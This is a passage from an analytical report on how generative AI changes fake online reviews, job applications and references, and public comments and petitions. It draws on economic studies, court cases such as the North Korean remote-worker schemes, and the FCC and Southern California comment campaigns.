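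### Looking for AI in the ratings

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of reviews that AI writes, and such a figure would include honest reviews that people had polished with AI as well as fakes. Lerman and colleagues took an indirect approach, using the dates when OpenAI released a better model or cut its prices. They reasoned that fakers would respond to these events but had no control over their timing. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified when it can link them to a real transaction or experience. If AI were helping fakers, unverified reviews should change after such an event, but verified ones should not.

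The researchers started from 13.8 million reviews written in 2023 and 2024, and compared the seven days before each of ten events with the seven days after. Verified reviews hardly changed. Relative to them, the share of unverified reviews giving one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share giving five stars fell by 0.46 points. The change was largest three to five days after the event. It appeared after new models were released but not after price cuts.

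That last detail makes sense because text already cost so little. In March 2023, OpenAI's cheap model cost $0.002 for 1,000 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, so that bought the text of more than twenty reviews. Any further saving was trivial compared with a broker's £4, but a model that wrote more convincing complaints could still be worth having.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms used the new models to attack competitors, and were more cautious about praising themselves because that carries a greater risk of detection. They also acknowledge that Trustpilot may remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints. They could see only reviews that had survived its filters, and they measured only the response to each new event, so they say they cannot estimate how common AI-written reviews are.

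The shift could also have an innocent explanation, since customers with real grievances may be more likely to write about them when a better chatbot has just come out. Verified reviewers have the same chatbots, but many were invited by a company to write and may have less to complain about. The researchers found no significant change in the length of reviews or in how much they resembled one another. A shift this small might not show up in those averages, but the text provides no independent evidence that AI was behind it. The study therefore suggests that AI-assisted attacks happen, but it is poor evidence of their scale.

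### Proof of purchase

If a review's text can't show that it is genuine, a website can ask for evidence that the reviewer was a customer. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they have trustworthy purchase verification. Verification doesn't guarantee that a review is genuine, because sellers in the older market for fake Amazon reviews paid for the purchase as well as the review. But it makes each fake review more expensive and leaves a record of a payment and usually a delivery address.

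Purchase checks add more expense for an attacker than for a seller who wants praise. Suppose a $33 kettle costs $12 to make and the marketplace takes a $5 fee. A seller who refunds a friendly reviewer loses only the production cost and the fee, or $17. A rival who wants to leave a one-star review pays the full $33, and $16 of that is profit for the business under attack. Unless the rival can return the kettle and keep the review up, purchase checks protect most against fake complaints, the kind of fake review that readers seem worst at spotting.

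Verification is weaker when the business decides who counts as a customer. A restaurant that supplies its own list of diners can include its staff. The fake reviews for the car-detailing business in Singapore described real jobs on real customers' cars, so they would all have passed a check that the job had taken place. Messaging the customers to confirm the reviews would have stopped them.

Requiring verification would also silence many honest people. About 40% of the reviews in Lerman and colleagues' data were unverified, and these averaged about one star lower than verified reviews of the same companies. Fakes may account for some of the gap, but businesses may also invite their happier customers to leave verified reviews, while angry customers post without being asked. A website that dropped unverified reviews could therefore have fewer fakes but overstate how satisfied customers are.

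### Penalties for the business

A business that buys reviews has a registered name, premises and customers, so it cannot escape a penalty by opening another account, as a banned reviewer can.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Consumer Reviews Rule took effect in October 2024. It prohibits fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience and reviews by insiders who do not disclose their connection, according to Inside Privacy. Because the rule concerns whether the experience was real, a customer can use AI to help write a truthful review without violating it. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation (KJK, 2026). If a fake review costs $5 and brings in $20 of profit, then by the inequality at the start of this report, the maximum penalty would make the review unprofitable even if the business had only about a 1 in 3,500 chance of paying it.

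So far the real chance has probably been lower. The commission sent its first ten warning letters in December 2025. The letters, which were not findings of guilt, concerned practices such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. By then, according to DLA Piper (2025), the commission had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, and that case was mainly about false earnings claims. At about the same time, it cleared an AI company of responsibility for fake reviews, despite an earlier settlement with the company. Newsroom America reported that in October 2026 the commission sued Digital Forensics Corporation, a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion, partly over alleged deceptive reviews.

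Britain banned fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined more than 100 firms that publish reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 of them. In response, 90% made changes, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), though policy changes don't necessarily remove fake reviews. In March 2026, the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the new law, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. One case concerns whether the funeral company Dignity had staff write praise for its crematoria, and another whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews, according to BCLP. The CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced the investigations.

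Neither allegation depends on AI. Both involve businesses getting reviews from people who already have accounts, which is still an easy way to find a believable reviewer. Singapore's regulator targeted the reputations of 45 of Tung's clients by requiring them to remove their fake reviews and display an apology for six months, online and at their premises.

These laws work best against fake praise, because the business that benefits is named at the top of the page. An anonymous one-star review could come from any competitor, a former employee or an extortionist, and the platform is better placed to respond to it. Google now pauses new reviews when a business receives a sudden burst of suspicious ones, which forces an attacker to post slowly and keep the accounts alive for longer. Osborne wants the law to require platforms to do more, including bans, warnings to shoppers and lower search rankings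 for products with bought reviews. Lower rankings would have mattered in the market that He and colleagues studied, where products kept their better search positions for months after Amazon had deleted many of the reviews.

Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up, but it has made no finding against the company. One could reasonably ask the same about any platform that earns a commission on the sales that fake reviews produce.

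On sites that let anyone post, the need for a believable account is now the main obstacle to fake reviews. Where the site checks purchases, having to buy the product is a second and often larger obstacle, especially for anyone attacking a rival. Writing the text is almost no obstacle, and it was never the main expense for sellers who were refunding the full price of the product. AI agents could weaken the protection that accounts provide by running hundreds of them for months and posting harmless reviews before the first paid one. Tung had automated nearly everything else but was still paying strangers on Telegram to post the reviews, which suggests that, at least for a small operator, a believable account was still worth buying from a person.

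## Job applications and references

Much of an employer's protection against dishonest job applications came from the effort of writing them, whereas the text was never the main expense of a fake review. A letter written for one job showed that the applicant had taken at least some trouble over it. References added a second protection, because somebody else had to spend time on the applicant and sign the result.

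### What a tailored letter revealed

The best measurements come from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap*, by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, studies about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications.

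A language model measured tailoring by grading each proposal against the job post on nine criteria, with up to two points for each. Five criteria concerned the particular job, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

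They measured effort by the time from a freelancer's first click on the job post to the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, although the click data gave a usable time for only 60% of applications.

Employers valued even this small effort. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers seem to have valued the tailoring in particular, since scores on the four general criteria made no clear difference. Their preference was reasonable, because freelancers who spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, as were those with higher scores.

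In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, proposals that took longer scored lower. By 2024, employers valued a score one standard deviation higher at only about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the job would go well. The time a freelancer spent on a proposal still predicted this, but employers cannot see it.

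The proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. But they could no longer learn much about the freelancer from the difference.

### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how this loss would affect hiring. They could not observe ability, so they built a model of the market before ChatGPT and inferred freelancers' ability from their choices. As in Spence's model, abler people find effort easier, so they treated freelancers who put unusual effort into a proposal as abler. Proposal scores had a correlation of 0.55 with this estimated ability.

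Some of that correlation is built in, because the same effort that raises the score also raises the estimate of ability. The link between effort and five-star ratings is better evidence that proposals gave real information about applicants.

The researchers used the model to simulate a market in which writing a proposal takes no effort and proposals reveal nothing. Nobody has observed such a market. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to need slightly higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge by. Hires fell most, by 24%, among freelancers who were both very able and expensive.

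The combined benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%. Employers gained very slightly because winning bids fell by 5%, which made up for the weaker hires. Freelancers as a group lost 4%, even though they no longer had to spend time writing. AI could therefore greatly change who gets the work while hardly changing the market's total value.

The simulation assumes that proposals become worthless, but in 2024 employers still gave them more than half as much weight as before. Better models may have reduced that weight since.

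### Falling back on work histories

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what employers on the same platform actually did when the writing tool arrived. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. Only freelancers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers compared them with other freelancers before and after its launch. They measured tailoring more simply, by how much the important words in a letter overlapped with those in the job post.

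Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most from access to it, which narrowed the gap between careful and careless writers. Freelancers usually put little effort into the generated letters, and submitted more than three-quarters of them within a minute of clicking the button.

Employers adjusted within a month. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (on this platform, a private conversation with the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between a tailored letter and a job offer disappeared. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who had not.

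Employers could not see who had used the tool, so even freelancers who still wrote every word themselves got less credit for their letters. For letters written without the tool, the link with callbacks weakened by 36%, compared with 70% for letters the tool had written. Some of the freelancers who did not use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead. The platform's tool may not account for all of the 52% fall, because that figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.

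Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarizes a freelancer's past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that freelancers completed, or wages.

This seems to conflict with Galdin and Silbert's earlier estimate that everything employers could see about a freelancer apart from the proposal, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. If that estimate is right, reputation is a poor substitute for a good letter, and employers who relied on reputation should have made worse hires.

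Part of the answer is that "ability" in the model means the kind that freelancers revealed through proposals. In the same data, reputation strongly predicted five-star ratings both before and after ChatGPT. So an employer can learn something useful from a work history, but very little of what the letter used to add.

The steady hiring figures are also inconclusive. The simulation predicts a fall of only 1.5% in the share of jobs filled, which would be easy to miss, and that share does not show who got the jobs. The same number of freelancers could be finding work even if fewer of the most able are hired.

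Newcomers have the most to lose. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued a freelancer with a high reputation about $87 more than one who had never been hired, and that a better letter could once make up about $26 of that difference. Cui and colleagues warn that the damage may be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who often have no record to show instead.

None of this requires anyone to lie, so punishing dishonest applicants would not restore the information that letters used to carry. But not all writing help destroys information. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Emma Wiles and co-authors in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied.

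### What employers could ask for instead

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, give a theoretical reason for employers to fall back on credentials. In their model, an employer can see credentials and work history but has to judge everything else from materials that applicants write, such as cover letters. Some applicants can polish these materials more easily than others, and this ability is unrelated to how well they would do the job. As the differences in this ability grow, the quality of a letter depends more on polish and becomes weaker evidence of the applicant's suitability. The best hiring rule then gets closer to choosing on credentials alone, and no better way of scoring the letters avoids this.

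The result depends on applicants becoming more unequal in their ability to polish their applications. That is plausible while some people use AI skillfully and others barely use it, but less plausible if everyone gets equally good tools.

Qian and Yu propose that employers hire people with strong credentials without asking them for a letter, and let some of the others qualify by writing a letter that meets a demanding standard. This second route would fill only a small share of the jobs, but it would provide most of the benefit that letters still can.

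Sparing the strongest candidates from competing on polish also saves effort. If everyone has to compete this way, applicants can put in almost as much effort as the job is worth to them, even when the letters no longer affect who gets it. The employer does none of this work, so it has little reason to stop asking for polished letters.

In a related model by Itai Ashlagi and colleagues, which Qian and Yu summarize, employers put more weight on experience as written materials become less informative, and may reject inexperienced people who would have done well. A fairly cheap extra assessment between the application and the full evaluation can give those people a chance again.

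In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) considers what happens when employers can combine written work with evidence AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. If weaker applicants can easily imitate a good letter, stronger ones may have to write a far better one to stand out. This can take more effort than AI saves, even if employers end up judging everyone correctly. A long enough trial removes the need for this extra effort, because weaker applicants can no longer keep up.

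In Vaccari's model, more testing sometimes leaves employers knowing less, because it leads the company that sells the AI tool to redesign and reprice it for weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. This requires a single seller that adapts its product to hiring practices, which is hard to imagine for general-purpose chatbots.

### Letters of recommendation

A reference is useful because it comes from someone with less to gain than the applicant. A former manager or professor gives up time to write it, and will find it harder to place the next candidate if this one performs badly. AI reduces the time needed to write a reference, but the writer's reputation is still at stake.

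The time spent writing a recommendation letter may itself have carried information. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) compared real and AI-generated letters for seven candidates for family medicine training posts at West Virginia University. Each candidate had two real letters from the application file, and the researchers generated a third with ChatGPT 3.5, using qualifications from the candidate's personal statement. Eight faculty members rated the letters' quality from 1 to 5 without knowing that AI had written any of them.

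| Candidates | Average rating of human letters | Average rating of AI letters |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| Lower-ranked | 2.85 | 4.17 |

The AI letters got better ratings overall, but they scored about the same for stronger and weaker candidates. The human letters scored 0.78 points higher for stronger candidates than for weaker ones. An unenthusiastic letter may be unfair to a student whose professor writes poorly, but it can also be a polite warning about the candidate.

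This was a very small study of one program, and the researchers had asked the raters to judge the letters rather than the candidates. The AI letters drew only on what the candidates had highlighted about themselves, without observations from anyone who had taught them. A professor who gave a model private notes about a student's strengths and weaknesses might get a letter that was both better written and more informative. Snedegar and colleagues suggest using AI in this supporting role, and note that the bodies overseeing medical residency applications had issued no formal guidance on it.

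### Forging a reference

A professor who signs a generated letter without much thought is still a real person whom the employer can telephone. Inventing a referee takes more work, and the amount depends on what the employer asks for.

Forging a reference letter requires suitable text, a plausible name and perhaps a copied letterhead, and AI can help produce all of these. Faking a telephone reference requires a person or machine to answer the number on the form and handle unexpected questions about the applicant. Friends have always been able to do this, and a language model with a synthetic voice might now be able to do it too. Cloning a real manager's voice would add little, because the employer usually doesn't know what the manager sounds like.

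An employment record is harder to forge because somebody else keeps it. The forger has to alter a real company's files, find an accomplice who works there or invent a company.

The reliability of a reference check depends heavily on who supplies the contact details. An applicant who provides the phone number also chooses who answers it. If the employer instead looks up the main number of the reference's company and asks for the personnel department, even a perfect fake voice is useless because the call never reaches it.

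Applicants can get around this check by inventing a past employer, if the hiring company looks no further than a website. IT Brew (2024) describes a US indictment of 14 North Koreans accused of earning at least $88 million from remote computing jobs between April 2017 and March 2023. They allegedly padded their résumés with jobs at nonexistent American companies and bought and designed websites for them. Nearly all of that period was before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An organization with enough to gain could already afford to fake a work history, and such workers can earn up to $300,000 a year each, according to the US Justice Department.

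### Applicants under false names

The best-documented false applicants are North Korean remote workers, who earn money for their country despite international sanctions. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) describes them as skilled and lists fabricated references, fake documents and deepfake video among their methods. Many can do the job, and they lie mainly about who they are and where they live.

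AI has made parts of the deception easier. The FBI (2025) reported in January that North Korean workers had used AI and face-swapping software in video interviews. An earlier FBI notice, which TweakTown reported, described complaints about applicants for remote jobs who appeared to be faking their voices and whose speech sometimes did not match their lip movements.

It is hard to say how common such applicants are. Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, reports an estimate by Endorsed, a hiring start-up that may benefit from employers' alarm. An application can also match a fraud pattern without being fraudulent.

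Court cases show more clearly what the schemes needed. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes the largest of three recent cases, a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. Helpers in the United States received laptops that companies had sent to their supposed new employees, connected the laptops so that workers abroad could use them, and set up shell companies and bank accounts to collect the pay. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026) covers the other two cases, which also involved laptops in the helpers' homes.

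| US helpers | Companies deceived | Money the scheme brought in | Payment to helpers | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 108 and 92 months for the two Wangs |
| Erick Prince | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | $89,000 to Prince | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

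The helpers received roughly 6% to 14% of the money. AI could not easily have replaced them, because somebody had to live at an American address and accept a parcel. According to the FBI (2025), US helpers also opened accounts on job sites, attended video interviews and helped the workers pay for AI models and background-check services.

These accomplices are also the people the police can reach. In the Wang case, investigators searched eight locations and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. Eight other defendants were still at large when the judge sentenced the two men. In the inequality at the start of this report, the penalty *F* is close to zero for a worker protected by a foreign government but very high for the person storing the laptops.

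Tighter identity checks have also made human help more necessary at the interview. *북, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (Hong, 2026), which relays an NBC News investigation, reports that North Korean teams have hired people from Iran, Syria, Lebanon and South Africa to sit video interviews for them. The teams' members had previously disguised themselves with AI filters, but some companies began asking applicants to make movements on camera or to criticize Kim Jong Un. A security firm identified at least 14 Iranians whom the teams had recruited since 2024, at least two of whom got job offers from American companies.

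The teams offered some of these stand-ins $500 a month. A convincing AI disguise would have saved them that money, though the amount is small compared with a programmer's salary. Hong also reports that the teams are outsourcing some of the work itself, apparently because they have more jobs than they can handle, so better checks may be only one reason for the hiring.

### Tests, meetings and telephone calls

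A supervised work trial can show much of what the letter used to reveal about ability, but it would not expose a skilled programmer using someone else's name.

Calling past employers can expose an invented job, but it cannot show that the applicant is the person in the records. The laptops sent to Knoot were addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. If an impostor also copies the victim's work history, past employers will truthfully confirm it.

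The employer therefore also has to check that the applicant is the person they claim to be. The FBI advises companies to contact past employers and schools directly, and to require fingerprinting or a drug test in person where possible. It also recommends keeping images from the interview to compare with later meetings, because one person may pass the interview and another do the job. This comparison takes little effort and can catch a stand-in, as long as the new employee has to appear on camera.

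Other FBI advice may stop working as video software improves. Asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face can disrupt AI-generated video for now, but it doesn't expose a human stand-in. Asking them to point the camera out of the window is a better test of location, but improved software could defeat that too.

Testing people properly takes time, and employers have more applicants than before. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. A supervised half-hour test for all 63 would take more than 31 hours, for a job that paid about $108 on average. An employer filling a permanent post can spend more on testing, but probably not enough to try out every applicant. Most will still need a quick way to decide whom to test, and if letters no longer help, they are likely to use work histories.

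Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire people for short exploratory periods and judge them by their work. This suits freelance work, where a small first project is normal. It is harder on someone who would have to leave a permanent position for a trial that might not lead to a job.

Employers can also ask people they already know for recommendations. A trusted colleague's recommendation is hard to fake and easy to check, and the colleague will hesitate to recommend someone unsuitable. Open-source programmers vouch for newcomers on the same principle. But relying on recommendations favors applicants who already know someone in the field, and shuts out many immigrants, career changers and people whose families and schools have no connection to it.

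In-person stages also exclude people, especially those who live far away, care for others or cannot afford the trip. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, India supplied the most freelancers and the United States the most employers, so requiring applicants to meet employers in person would rule out much of the market. An identity check at an office near the applicant would exclude fewer people, and the employer could then interview and test the applicant remotely.

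An employer may still never choose to test people who have no work history and no introduction. Reserving a few places for them in a short supervised test would take the employer a few hours. On a platform like Freelancer.com, that might be too long to spend on a single $108 job, but the platform could run the test once and show the result to every employer.

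## Petitions and public comments

Officials usually read public comments to learn about both the people who wrote them and those who didn't. Comments can indicate how many people care about a decision, how strongly they feel, and what they know that the officials don't. A count is useful only if each name belongs to a separate person who agreed to take part, so it depends on how hard it is to fake identities. The effort of writing a comment used to show how strongly someone felt, and offering useful knowledge took expertise, or at least experience of the road or factory under discussion.

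Even honest use of AI changes how officials should interpret the number of letters they receive. Suppose they know from experience that one in fifty people who strongly oppose a rule will write a letter. If they receive 200 letters, they can estimate that about 10,000 people strongly oppose the rule. If AI makes writing so easy that one in ten writes, the correct estimate is only 2,000, and an official who relies on the old ratio will think the opposition is five times as large as it is.

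### Borrowed names

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. New York's attorney general investigated and found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*.

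| Who submitted the fake comments | Number | Position on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working for Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | Against |
| A 19-year-old student in California | More than 7.7 million | For |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | For |

The student used software to submit comments under fake names. The industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six lead generators, companies that collect the contact details of possible customers, to solicit comments with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they copied names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed to take part. One used details from a data breach that somebody had posted online. The attorney general found no evidence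 that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but said the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs.

Fake petition signatures and public comments are harder to detect when they use copied names instead of invented ones, because a copied name matches a real person at a real address. Someone will discover the fraud only if they ask that person whether they signed or commented.

None of this required a language model, but repetitive wording gave the campaigns away. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. A language model could have worded every comment differently. Repetition didn't prove forgery, though, because honest campaigns also hand out form letters.

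About 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules and 8.5 million opposed them. The industry group did not need a majority, because its aim, according to its internal documents, was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. More than three years after the repeal, three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, roughly what the whole campaign had cost. The penalty could punish the companies, but it came too late to protect the decision.

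### Letters to legislators

Officials also read letters one at a time, and the wording matters more when they do. In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer machine-written letters as readily as human ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote new ones modeled on them. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators and compared reply rates for the human and machine-written letters, assuming that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message.

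Legislators replied to the machine-written letters only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, but the gap was about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the machine-written letters contained strange mistakes, and at least one legislator noticed that a "Rebecca Johnson" had described herself as a single father.

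A reply is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded, since some offices try to answer everybody. Still, even an error-prone model could get an official's attention, and current models make far fewer mistakes. Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to be wary of letters with no local detail. That advice is less useful now, because a model given the supposed sender's address can easily mention a nearby school.

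One suggestion is that legislators rely less on the volume of mail and more on polls and town meetings, because language models would make letters a weaker sign of which issues matter to people.

### The gas heater rules in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025, it considered sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters, and fees on new gas ones starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. It estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The district then received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. On June 6, the board rejected the rules seven to five, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished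 *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, but he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

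Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes two odd features of the emails. One email thanked the district's executive director for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others that appeared to be from different people were sent from the same CiviClick address. Neither oddity proves forgery. A careless template could explain the first, and a platform that sends letters for its users might well send them all from one address.

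Staff therefore contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed sending a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

Three denials are a good reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence of how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of all the senders, the share of false emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not a random sample, because 167 people never answered. Depending on how many of those 167 really sent their letters, between 3 and 170 of the 172 letters were false. People who had never heard of the letter may have been more likely to reply because it alarmed them, or less likely because they took the inquiry for a scam. Some of those who denied sending a letter may have filled in a form and forgotten about it.

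A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, later reached four more people on the list, and all four said they had not sent the emails, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). This adds to the suspicion, but the campaigner had an interest in the answer, and four is again a very small number.

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, also denies using AI in this campaign, although the company offers clients software that turns people's answers to questions about an issue into a personal letter. Clevinger said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, about 4% responded, which is not obviously too high for people the company had picked as likely to agree. Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results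 in advance. A guarantee gives any supplier a motive to invent whatever it cannot collect, as the lead generators did in 2017, but that is not evidence that CiviClick did so.

Some later accounts went well beyond this evidence. In a letter supporting a state bill, a coalition of local governments wrote that the consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had denied signing them. The district had found three such people when it checked, and nobody has established what part AI played.

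It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about costs. The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way, so even a modest influence could have changed the outcome.

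Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, at least ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent the emails that air regulators received in their names. Sierra Club (2026) identifies the organizer as the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by a business group whose members include Chevron. The coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises its AI. When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

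Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the two California campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Prosecutors had not opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026, and they do not seem to have announced one since. An investigator with legal powers could demand CiviClick's records of who had agreed to what, which would settle far more than emailing the senders again.

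### What a petition needs besides text

One person can write a petition, but it needs signatures from other people. AI makes the writing easier, and a study of the petition website Change.org shows that easier writing can achieve little without willing signers.

In 2023, the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses this delay as a natural experiment, with data from 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. The researchers subtracted the change in Australian petitions from the change in the other three countries over the same weeks. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people with access to the tool. Some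 people in all four countries were presumably also using ChatGPT, but the researchers had detected similar levels of AI use in Australia and the other countries before the launch.

The median petition, previously 110 words long, grew by about 54 words, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. Short verbs such as "stop" had been the most common in titles, but words like "implement" became more frequent. Independent readers rated the petitions written with access to the tool as clearly better written and more persuasive.

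None of this won petitions more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points. That estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change, but an improvement of more than about 1.3 points is unlikely. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. Both are low thresholds, but most petitions don't reach them. In the main period of the study, only 39% reached ten signatures.

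The researchers also looked at people who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards. Comments appeared on 40.5% of their first petitions and 35.7% of their second. Second petitions tended to do worse even when people wrote both without the tool, so AI does not explain the whole decline.

Corpus and colleagues suggest several explanations, which they could not test. The tool may improve a petition's style without adding substance, or readers may distrust text that sounds like AI. People may also feel less attached to a petition they did not write, and so promote it less. This last possibility matters most for screening by effort. A petition usually gets its first signatures because its author urges friends and neighbors to sign, and someone who spent an evening writing it may be more willing to do that than someone who had the tool write it.

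Before the tool arrived, writing quality also predicted success well. Afterwards it predicted success weakly or even negatively, much as tailored proposals on Freelancer.com stopped predicting good work.

The study measured support from other users, not fraud. Change.org asks signers for a name and a zip code, and the lead generators of 2017 had millions of names and addresses. Someone with such a list could try to start a petition and sign it with those names. A large signature count on an online petition is therefore weak evidence of support unless the website has another way to tell real signers from false ones.

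Signatures that put a measure or candidate on the ballot are harder to fake. In the United States, election officials compare them with the voter rolls, often by checking a random sample. For example, a campaign that needs 100,000 valid signatures might hand in 120,000. If officials check 500 at random and find 20% invalid, they can estimate that about 96,000 are valid, which is close enough to the threshold to justify checking the rest. A copied name and address may pass a search of the rolls, but where officials also compare handwriting, the forger has to imitate the voter's signature. A language model does not help with imitating handwriting, and officials do not judge how well the petition is written.

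This check burdens honest people too. Voters who have moved without updating their registration may find that their signatures do not count.

### Whether numbers should matter

One response to fake comments is that officials should not have been counting comments at all. In US rulemaking, an agency has to consider the relevant points people raise and give reasons for its decision. Comments are not formally votes, and a good objection has the same legal force whether one person makes it or a million do. On this view, the 18 million fake comments in 2017 should have had no influence, because hardly any of them contained a new argument.

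Judging comments by their content rather than their number works well for questions of fact. If the air district had overestimated the pollution from water heaters, one engineer could have shown it, and 20,000 letters would have added nothing. It works less well when the decision depends on what people are willing to accept. The air district's board consists of elected officials and appointees, who can reasonably consider whether households would tolerate a higher price for a new heater. Ignoring the number of comments altogether would also favor companies that can pay for lawyers and technical reports.

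Comments are a poor measure of public opinion even when every one is real. They come only from people who heard about the proposal and had time to write, and an organized campaign can multiply the comments on one side. Officials who need to know what most residents think would learn more from a well-run poll. Comments are better suited to finding arguments and problems that officials missed.

Agencies already struggle to read all the comments they receive. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) gives the example of a revision to the federal standard for fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. Some agencies now use AI for this work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting or opposing a rule, according to Lee (2026), in *AI Push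 in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. This creates a legal difficulty because agencies must show reasoned decision-making, and it is generally not possible to understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions.

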